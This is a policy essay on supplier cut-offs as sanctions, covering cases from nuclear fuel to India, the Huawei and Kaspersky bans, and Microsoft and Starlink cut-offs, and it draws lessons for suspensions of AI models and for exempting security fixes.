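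The restrictions were more damaging over the long run, because India has little good uranium of its own. By 2008 a fuel shortage was holding its reactors to about half their capacity. An agreement with the United States that year reopened the nuclear trade, and India accepted international inspections at its civilian reactors while keeping the nuclear weapons it had tested again in 1998.

Canada agreed to resume sales to India in 2010, but Physics Today's *Canada finalizes deal to allow nuclear fuel exports to India* (2012) reports that arguments over supervising the fuel delayed the final arrangements by two more years. The two countries have since signed a $2.6 billion uranium supply deal, according to The Tribune's *India, Canada ink $2.6 bn uranium supply pact*. After more than 30 years, India had partly conceded on inspections, and its suppliers had conceded more by accepting a customer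 with nuclear weapons.

### Aircraft that outlast their support

The United States sold Iran billions of dollars' worth of weapons in the 1970s, while the Shah was in power, including the F-14, then one of the most advanced fighters in the world. Iran had received 79 of the 80 F-14s it ordered when American technicians left and official supplies of parts stopped. The Cato Institute's *Risky Business*, a critical study of American arms sales, notes that Iran used its American weapons against Iraq after the 1979 revolution.

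The embargo greatly reduced Iran's F-14 fleet, but the air force kept some aircraft flying by stripping others for parts, making parts locally and buying them through smugglers. In 2007 the Pentagon was still worried enough to stop selling surplus F-14 parts to anyone. Outside estimates of how many F-14s Iran could fly in a given year vary too widely to calculate a yearly rate of loss, but some were still flying in the 2020s.

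An air force can keep a fighter on the ground most of the time and accept a high risk when it flies, but airlines have much less freedom to do either. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned the supply of aircraft, parts and maintenance to Russia, and Airbus and Boeing stopped supporting the several hundred of their jets that Russian airlines were flying.

That June the Russian government advised airlines to strip some foreign jets for parts so that the others could fly until at least 2025. Reuters reported in August that Aeroflot was already doing so, and that one of the stripped jets was an almost new Airbus A350. Parts also arrived through countries that had not joined the ban. Reuters counted at least $1.2 billion worth in customs records between May 2022 and June 2023. The ban had not shut the industry down by 2024, when Russian airlines carried about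 112 million passengers, compared with 95 million in 2022.

The newest jets were among the hardest to keep in service. The airline S7 grounded many of its latest Airbus models because it could not get the specialist work their American engines needed. Older models have more parts in circulation and more mechanics who know them.

The effect on safety is harder to judge. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines Airbus A320 landed in a wheat field in Siberia after a hydraulic failure, and everyone on board survived. Poor maintenance might have caused the failure, but hydraulic systems also fail on aircraft with full support. To measure the effect of losing support, investigators would need the rate of serious faults per flight for each aircraft type before and after 2022, along with comparable figures from airlines that kept their support. Russia's airlines also had plenty of usable aircraft in 2022,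 so any decline in safety may appear late.

### Starlink's list of approved terminals

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, works through small dishes called terminals. SpaceX can stop serving a terminal at any time, so its customers depend on it much as users of a hosted AI model depend on the developer. Ukraine's army relies heavily on the service. Russian forces also obtained terminals through intermediaries, and Ukrainian officials complained in January 2026 that Russia was fitting them to attack drones.

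In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted service in Ukraine to terminals on an approved list. The list let SpaceX refuse one dish while serving another nearby. Blocking an area would not have worked, because the two armies were often only a few kilometres apart and the front line moved.

Ukrainian officials said within days that Russian units had lost their connections. They also acknowledged that some Ukrainian units had lost service because their terminals, many of them bought privately by volunteers, were not yet registered. Both reports came from one side in a war and neither included a count, but they are still good evidence that a supplier can cut off some users of a hosted service without cutting off everyone.

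SpaceX could do this because the Ukrainian government could identify the legitimate users. Anthropic had no list of legitimate users when it received the June order, so it switched off two models for all its customers. A list can fail if someone registers a terminal for the enemy or if enemy soldiers capture an approved one, so SpaceX and Ukraine would have to keep checking it.

The restriction was meant to deny Russia a tool, and it could succeed without Russia's agreement. Russia also had no comparable satellite network of its own. Its forces could use radio links and cables, but these were slower to set up or easier to disrupt.

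### What 191 attempts with arms supplies achieved

Individual cases can mislead because historians tend to write about the dramatic ones. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, compiled 191 US attempts between 1950 and 1992 to use arms supplies to influence the recipient country. He tested 16 factors that might explain which attempts succeeded.

The United States was more likely to succeed when it offered a reward, when it supplied more of the recipient's weapons, and when the recipient had a civilian government. Attempts to change a country's foreign policy succeeded more often than other attempts. The United States also succeeded more often in the first half of the Cold War, when it was generally more powerful.

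The Cato Institute reports that Sislin counted 80 of the attempts, or 42%, as successes. It objects that 30 of these were really purchases, in which Washington traded arms for military bases or raw materials, or used them to encourage further arms sales. Without those 30, the success rate falls to 50 out of 161, or 31%.

That correction probably goes too far, because it removes successful purchases but leaves any failed ones in the total. If 20 of the failures were also attempts to buy something, the rate would be 50 out of 141, or 35%. Cato wants the United States to sell far fewer weapons, and the lower figure suits its argument. On either calculation, most attempts to influence a recipient failed.

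Withholding aid also has a poor record. In 1986 the Reagan administration began threatening countries that often voted against the United States at the United Nations, and it reduced aid in roughly 20 cases over the next two years. Cato cites an analysis that found no connection between changes in American aid and recipients' votes.

### The countries that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that failures like these show only part of what a threat can do. He studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and American sanctions meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He finds that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting one.

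According to Morgan and Kobayashi's *Talking to the Hand*, the leading view is that sanctions are a form of bargaining, in which each side acts partly on how it expects the other to respond. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of penalties for nuclear programmes much more believable. Countries that depended on American trade, aid or troops then had a strong reason not to start one. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated ones with little to lose, or ones that wanted the bomb badly enough to accept the penalties. The US therefore imposed its sanctions mainly on the countries least likely to give in.

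An invented example shows how much this can distort the figures. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, and 12 drop the idea because they fear US sanctions. The other eight go ahead, and Washington imposes sanctions on them, which stop one. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find one success in eight, or 12.5%, but the threat and the sanctions together stopped 13 of the 20, or 65%.

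The real count is close to the first of those figures. In a later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller found that sanctions succeeded against only three of 22 programmes already under way, about 14%. In Saunders and colleagues' discussion of the book, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compares the problem to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets police write, which leaves out the drivers who slow down to avoid a ticket.

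Sanctions can still work on a running programme if the government has misjudged the risk. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before Congress acted and did not expect punishment. Both depended heavily on the United States and gave up their programmes. A government may also find that sanctions hurt more than it expected, especially when many countries join in. Miller explains the retreats of Iraq and, for a time, Iran this way. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds Pakistan as a case where a credible threat held back a programme, though it is an awkward example because Pakistan tested a bomb in 1998.

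The same reasoning could apply to arms. *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict* (Kinsella, 1998) proposes that weapons make a country more inclined to confront others, while dependence on a supplier restrains it, because the supplier might withhold deliveries in a crisis. A list of suspended shipments would not show this restraint.

### What the critics answer

Miller found that dependence on the United States made a nuclear programme less likely once the new laws were in force. This evidence of deterrence is indirect, because nobody can count the countries that wanted a bomb but held back for fear of sanctions. His critics mostly accept the pattern but doubt that American sanctions explain all of it.

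Fuhrmann points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. It took effect in 1970, only a few years before the American laws. Miller accounted for whether each country had joined, but the treaty may also have changed the behaviour of countries outside it. Fuhrmann considers adding a separate measure for the years after 1970, but notes that it would overlap so much with Miller's measure, which starts after 1976, that their effects might be impossible to separate.

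Julia Macdonald, another participant, raises a similar problem. The main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their restrictions in the mid-1970s, so some countries may have held back because they could not buy what they needed. She acknowledges that by some accounts the exporters' group had little effect until the 1990s. She also warns that a government that defies a threat may still have believed it. Taiwan may have believed the American threats but hoped to keep its work secret, or feared that Washington would abandon it whatever Taiwan did.

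Sarkar argues that the threat was inconsistent. Besides the waivers for Indian fuel, Washington overlooked Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. A government could reasonably have concluded that it would escape punishment if it made itself useful enough. But few countries could expect to be as useful as Pakistan was in the 1980s, so the exceptions do not show that Taiwan or South Korea had any reason to feel safe.

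The critics have shown that it is uncertain how much of the restraint was due to American threats. That does not justify counting only the sanctions Washington imposed, which would be wrong even if the treaty accounted for most of the restraint. Andrew Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union's part in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but he finds the evidence for American sanctions convincing.

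The threat may also be losing force. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses that the target must believe it can avoid sanctions by holding back, a condition governments often overlook. The United States gave other governments a reason to doubt this when it left its nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) think American policy is becoming less effective for broader reasons, including a less favourable balance of power and political division at home.

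### Delay or surrender

A cut-off mostly caused delay when the target, like China or India, already had the basic equipment and skills, wanted the result badly, and could find another supplier or learn to do the work. Targets were more likely to give in when they relied on one supplier for something they valued more than the forbidden activity, as Taiwan relied on American protection. They were also more likely to give in if doing so would restore the support, which is why ZTE accepted American terms. This is consistent with Sislin's finding that rewards make compliance more likely.

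Researchers can check most of these conditions for AI before a government acts:

| Condition for surrender | What to check for AI |
|---|---|
| The target relies heavily on one supplier | Share of its AI work that runs on that supplier's models or chips |
| No one else will fill the gap | Scores of rival models on the same tasks, and how long a practice switch takes |
| The target cannot do the work itself | Whether it holds model weights, spare chips and trained repairers |
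| The threat is believable | How often officials have refused licences, and how often they have granted exceptions |
| Giving in ends or prevents the cut-off | Whether the order states its terms, and whether officials kept to earlier ones |
| The target values the service more than what it must give up | No reliable measure in advance |

By several of these criteria, China is unlikely to give in. It has capable models of its own and began building an AI industry long before the current restrictions, so by Miller's reasoning it is the kind of target on which sanctions usually fail. A threat might have more influence on a country that relies on American chips and is still deciding whether to buy Chinese ones. If the threat worked, no cut-off would occur, so researchers would have to look for its effect in what such countries chose not to buy.

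## What a cut-off costs in lost customers and unpatched systems

A cut-off may lead customers who were never its target to look for another supplier in case they are cut off next, and each one that leaves makes the next threat weaker. Some targets also keep running old software without security fixes, and criminals can use those machines to attack other people. Both effects influence whether a government or supplier can use the lever again.

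### A prosecutor loses his email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a tribunal in The Hague that tries war crimes. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* recounts an Associated Press report from that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both statements could be true, because Smith was referring to the court as a whole rather than to Khan's account.

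Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs on the Business and Trade Committee in February 2026 that the court, not Microsoft, decided to disconnect Khan (*Oral evidence*, 2026). When an MP suggested that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction, he answered "We did", then repeated that the court can switch its own users on and off. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence, though it still says the court controlled its users' access. Other customers probably care less about who disconnected Khan than about the fact that an American sanction cut an official off from his email.

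The court confirmed on 31 October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. The change affected about 1,800 workstations, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. Eleven months later the deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, said the court had moved to openDesk and found workarounds for banking and health insurance (Reuters' *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions, FT reports* (2026)).

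The court buys more than office software from American firms. In 2022 it signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne, which its prosecutors use to store and search evidence. The deputy prosecutor did not mention replacing it. European suppliers can also withdraw. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions.

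The United States put the whole court under sanctions on 9 October 2026. By then the court had had 20 months to prepare and had been paying its staff months in advance. The earlier, milder sanctions on individuals had made these easier to withstand.

### A refinery and an intelligence unit

Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner whose largest owners include Russia's Rosneft, runs about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Nayara said it could no longer access its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full (PTI, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It accused Microsoft of acting on its own reading of European law.

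Nayara sued in Delhi. The services stopped on a Monday and returned at 10 a.m. that Wednesday, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). Microsoft said it was committed to all its customers in India and was discussing the matter with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Nayara cut its refinery's output around that time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The software cut-off was too short to show how a longer one would have affected the refinery.

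In the third case, Microsoft enforced its own terms of service. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In late September, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had examined its own business records and never opened the customer's files. He acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not see.

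The Israeli military did not comment. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*). Microsoft ended its part in the surveillance but may not have interrupted it for long.

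This third cut-off probably gave other customers the least reason to leave, because any customer could read the rule beforehand and stay within it. Nayara, by contrast, had broken none of Microsoft's rules, so a company in a similar position could protect itself only by having another supplier ready.

### What customers said and did after June 2026

Two days after the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than 100 technology and security executives wrote to the administration. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that they included people from Adobe, Zoom and Google. They wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders and "created market uncertainty". But they still asked for the models back, and one consultant expected sensible companies to seek as much access as they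 could get.

The training company QA argued in a sponsored post published by ISACA that organisations outside the United States and China now had to think about resilience and diversification. It cited plans for more technological independence in the EU, Canada and Britain. The post is an opinion piece and does not name a customer that changed supplier.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many customers added a second supplier or moved to open-weight models because of the suspension. Such figures would be hard to interpret. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable returned, at a much lower price than leading American models. A business that switched to it in August might have done so to save money.

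There is better evidence on public bodies, though it concerns Microsoft's office software and not AI models. It shows how far behind the announcements the switching can be:

| Public body | Plan | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ICC | Replace Microsoft's office software | Done, according to the court |
| Swiss federal government | Test openDesk as a replacement for Microsoft 365 | Trial under way |
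| Dutch government | Build an open-source working environment | Trials under way, first release expected at the end of 2027 |
| Dutch tax authority | Abandon Microsoft's public cloud | Still using Microsoft's software |

The Swiss trial will cost about $11 million, according to TechSpot's *Switzerland is paying $11 million to stop using Outlook and Teams* (2026). Kobie's *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial* (2026) describes it as a test of whether the government can drop Microsoft, so the government may still decide to stay. Haslam's *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft* (2026) links the Dutch project to the sanctions on the ICC, but a trial with no finished product has not yet taken much business from Microsoft.

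The Dutch tax authority went ahead with Microsoft for a year after Khan lost his email, even though the Netherlands hosts the ICC. Slashdot's *Dutch Tax Authorities Cancel Microsoft 365 Cloud Rollout, Turn Toward Open Source* (2026) quotes a ZDNet report that about 5,000 of the authority's employees had already moved to Microsoft's cloud when a government advisory council recommended a reversal in June 2026. The council's reasons included weak encryption and the lack of an exit plan as well as sovereignty. The authority still plans to run Outlook on its own computers, and to bring in European tools for storage and collaboration only in 2027 and 2028. In a survey published around the same time, 94% of EU organisations called digital sovereignty important, but that is weak evidence of what they will buy.

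Customers can leave a hosted AI model faster than they can leave an office system that holds years of documents and that their staff are used to. The US Treasury, for example, dropped Claude within a week. The exceptions are customers who need something only one or two models can do, such as the security teams that were using Mythos to find flaws.

Suppliers may also give up some of their power over customers to keep them from leaving. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft was prepared to defend government customers in American courts, and that it sells a version of its cloud, Azure Local, that can run for a time without a connection. A customer that buys Azure Local is still a Microsoft customer, so it would not be counted as lost, but an order to disconnect it would take longer to do harm.

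### How unpatched faults pile up

A cut-off creates a risk of unpatched systems when the software, chips or models are on the customer's own computers, because losing access to a hosted model leaves nothing running that needs a patch.

People keep finding flaws that have been in software since its release. The main public catalogue of software flaws gained about 40,000 entries in 2024. When a supplier fixes a flaw, attackers can compare the new version with the old to see what changed, then write an attack for machines that still have the flaw. Every fix a supplier sends to its other customers can therefore help someone break into the systems of a customer it has cut off.

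Suppose, for illustration, that researchers find one serious flaw a month in a server's software, and that attackers have a 0.2% chance each month of exploiting any particular open flaw on that server. A server that gets no fixes has one open flaw in the first month, two in the second, and *n* in month *n*. Its chance of a break-in within *n* months is:

1 − 0.998^(*n*(*n* + 1)/2)

If the owner fixes each flaw before the next appears, the chance is only 1 − 0.998^*n*.

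| Time since the cut-off | Chance of a break-in without fixes | With monthly fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14% | 2% |
| 24 months | 45% | 5% |
| 36 months | 74% | 7% |

The percentages depend on the invented rates, and isolating the server would lower them. More generally, the risk starts small and grows faster each month, so a cut-off that looks harmless after three months may no longer look harmless after two years.

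An unpatched system can also put people other than its owner at risk. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows, and two months later a self-spreading program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries. The health service in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Microsoft then issued a free fix for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier. It evidently decided that leaving those old machines exposed was worse than giving away a fix.

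AI models that find software flaws quickly make the problem more urgent. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction on such models could slow patching. The June order may therefore have delayed software repairs even for people who did not use Mythos.

### Huawei's networks and Kaspersky's antivirus

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its trade blacklist, which stopped American firms from supplying it without a licence. Mobile operators around the world, including small companies in rural America, used Huawei's equipment. Within days the department issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers keep supporting networks and phone models already in use, including with software updates, and tell Huawei about security flaws.

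The licence was meant to last 90 days, but operators needed longer, and the department extended it five times, until 13 August 2020. Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 to help small American operators replace Chinese equipment, and had to add about $3 billion at the end of 2024. When the licence ended, the department kept a narrow permission for sharing information about security flaws in existing networks.

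In June 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. Antivirus software loses value within weeks if it stops receiving descriptions of new malicious programs, and the department intended this effect. People could legally keep using the software at their own risk, but officials urged them to replace it.

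The department reasoned that Moscow could order Kaspersky to send harmful code through an update or to hold back a necessary one. Kaspersky called the concerns theoretical. That September, it transferred about a million American customers to another company's product, UltraAV. On many computers, Kaspersky's program removed itself and installed the replacement, and some owners who had missed the notice thought they had a virus. The transfer kept customers protected, but it also showed how much an antivirus company can do to a customer's machine through an update.

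The two decisions can be reconciled. The US government trusted the American suppliers that were sending updates to Huawei's networks, but it did not trust Kaspersky, whose updates were themselves the suspected danger. Also, a household can replace antivirus software in an afternoon, whereas a rural operator has to climb its towers to replace equipment. Stopping updates on purpose is reasonable where officials distrust the sender and users can switch before the deadline. The Huawei licence is the better model for most AI cut-offs, in which a government wants to restrict the customer and does not object to the supplier.

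### Whether to exempt safety fixes

An exemption would let a supplier keep repairing security flaws and dangerous faults after it stopped selling new products, adding features and improving performance. For AI systems, the exemption could cover firmware patches, warnings about newly discovered ways around a model's safeguards, and updates to a safety classifier that a customer runs itself. It would keep protecting patients, passengers and neighbouring networks that had no part in the dispute. Other customers would also see that a dispute with Washington would not leave them exposed to criminals, which might make them slower to switch suppliers.

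The sanctions on the ICC also give American companies six months to wind down their business with the court, according to Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). Quell's *‘Piece by piece’* (2026) describes the court as cut off from American technology companies, but Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports a separate exemption for information technology services. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) reproduces the licence's title, which refers to telecommunications and enterprise software. The administration said it wanted to cripple the court, but it chose to leave some of the court's software connections in place.

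The objection to servicing a rival's systems is that making them safer also makes them more useful, so someone who wants to slow China's AI industry has no reason to repair its servers. A firmware update that stops chips from crashing gives their owner more computing power, even if its purpose is safety. Patching a rival's military network would make it harder for American spies to get in.

That objection is strong for an isolated military cluster, where an unpatched flaw threatens few outsiders, and for chipmaking machines inside a factory. It is much weaker for a hospital, a mobile network or any server reachable from the public internet. Huawei's experience also suggests that maintaining old equipment does not have to undermine a wider restriction. The chip restrictions hurt Huawei even though its older networks had been getting updates. Its revenue grew in 2019 and 2020, while the maintenance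 licence was mostly in force, then fell by more than a quarter in 2021, after Washington had restricted its supply of chips and it had sold its budget phone brand, Honor.

Suppliers would have to separate safety fixes from other updates, which takes work but is possible. For years, Microsoft offered some Windows customers a monthly package with only security fixes. A government could require that kind of package and have an independent laboratory check that it contained no speed improvements. The target might still refuse the package. Chinese officials who suspected a backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chip would have reason to wonder what else an American patch contained. Suppliers might therefore need to let the customer's engineers inspect the code.

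### Measuring how fast the lever wears out

If each cut-off drives away a share *s* of the remaining spending that depends on a supplier, and nothing replaces it, the fraction left after *n* cut-offs is (1 − *s*)^*n*. At 2%, a government could impose ten cut-offs and still have 82% of the original dependence. At 20%, three cut-offs would remove about half. The published evidence does not show which figure is closer for hosted AI.

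AI developers and cloud companies have the records to show whether a cut-off drives customers away. They could give researchers monthly customer spending by country from January 2026 onward, with names removed. The researchers would compare businesses that had been using Fable or Mythos with similar ones that used only Anthropic's other models, and foreign businesses with American ones. If foreign users of the suspended models moved more of their spending to rivals in the year after the suspension than the other groups did, the suspension would be the likely cause. If that shift faded within a few months, it would suggest that customers forgive a single cut-off.

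Contracts would show changes that spending figures miss. Researchers could compare AI contracts signed before and after June 2026, starting with public tenders, which many governments publish. They would look for longer notice periods, a right to retrieve data after a suspension, a copy of the model for emergencies, and a promise to keep supplying security fixes. They would also need to ask about backup suppliers, because the small monthly fee a bank pays to keep a second supplier on standby would barely show in the spending figures, even though it might limit the disruption from the next cut-off to an afternoon.
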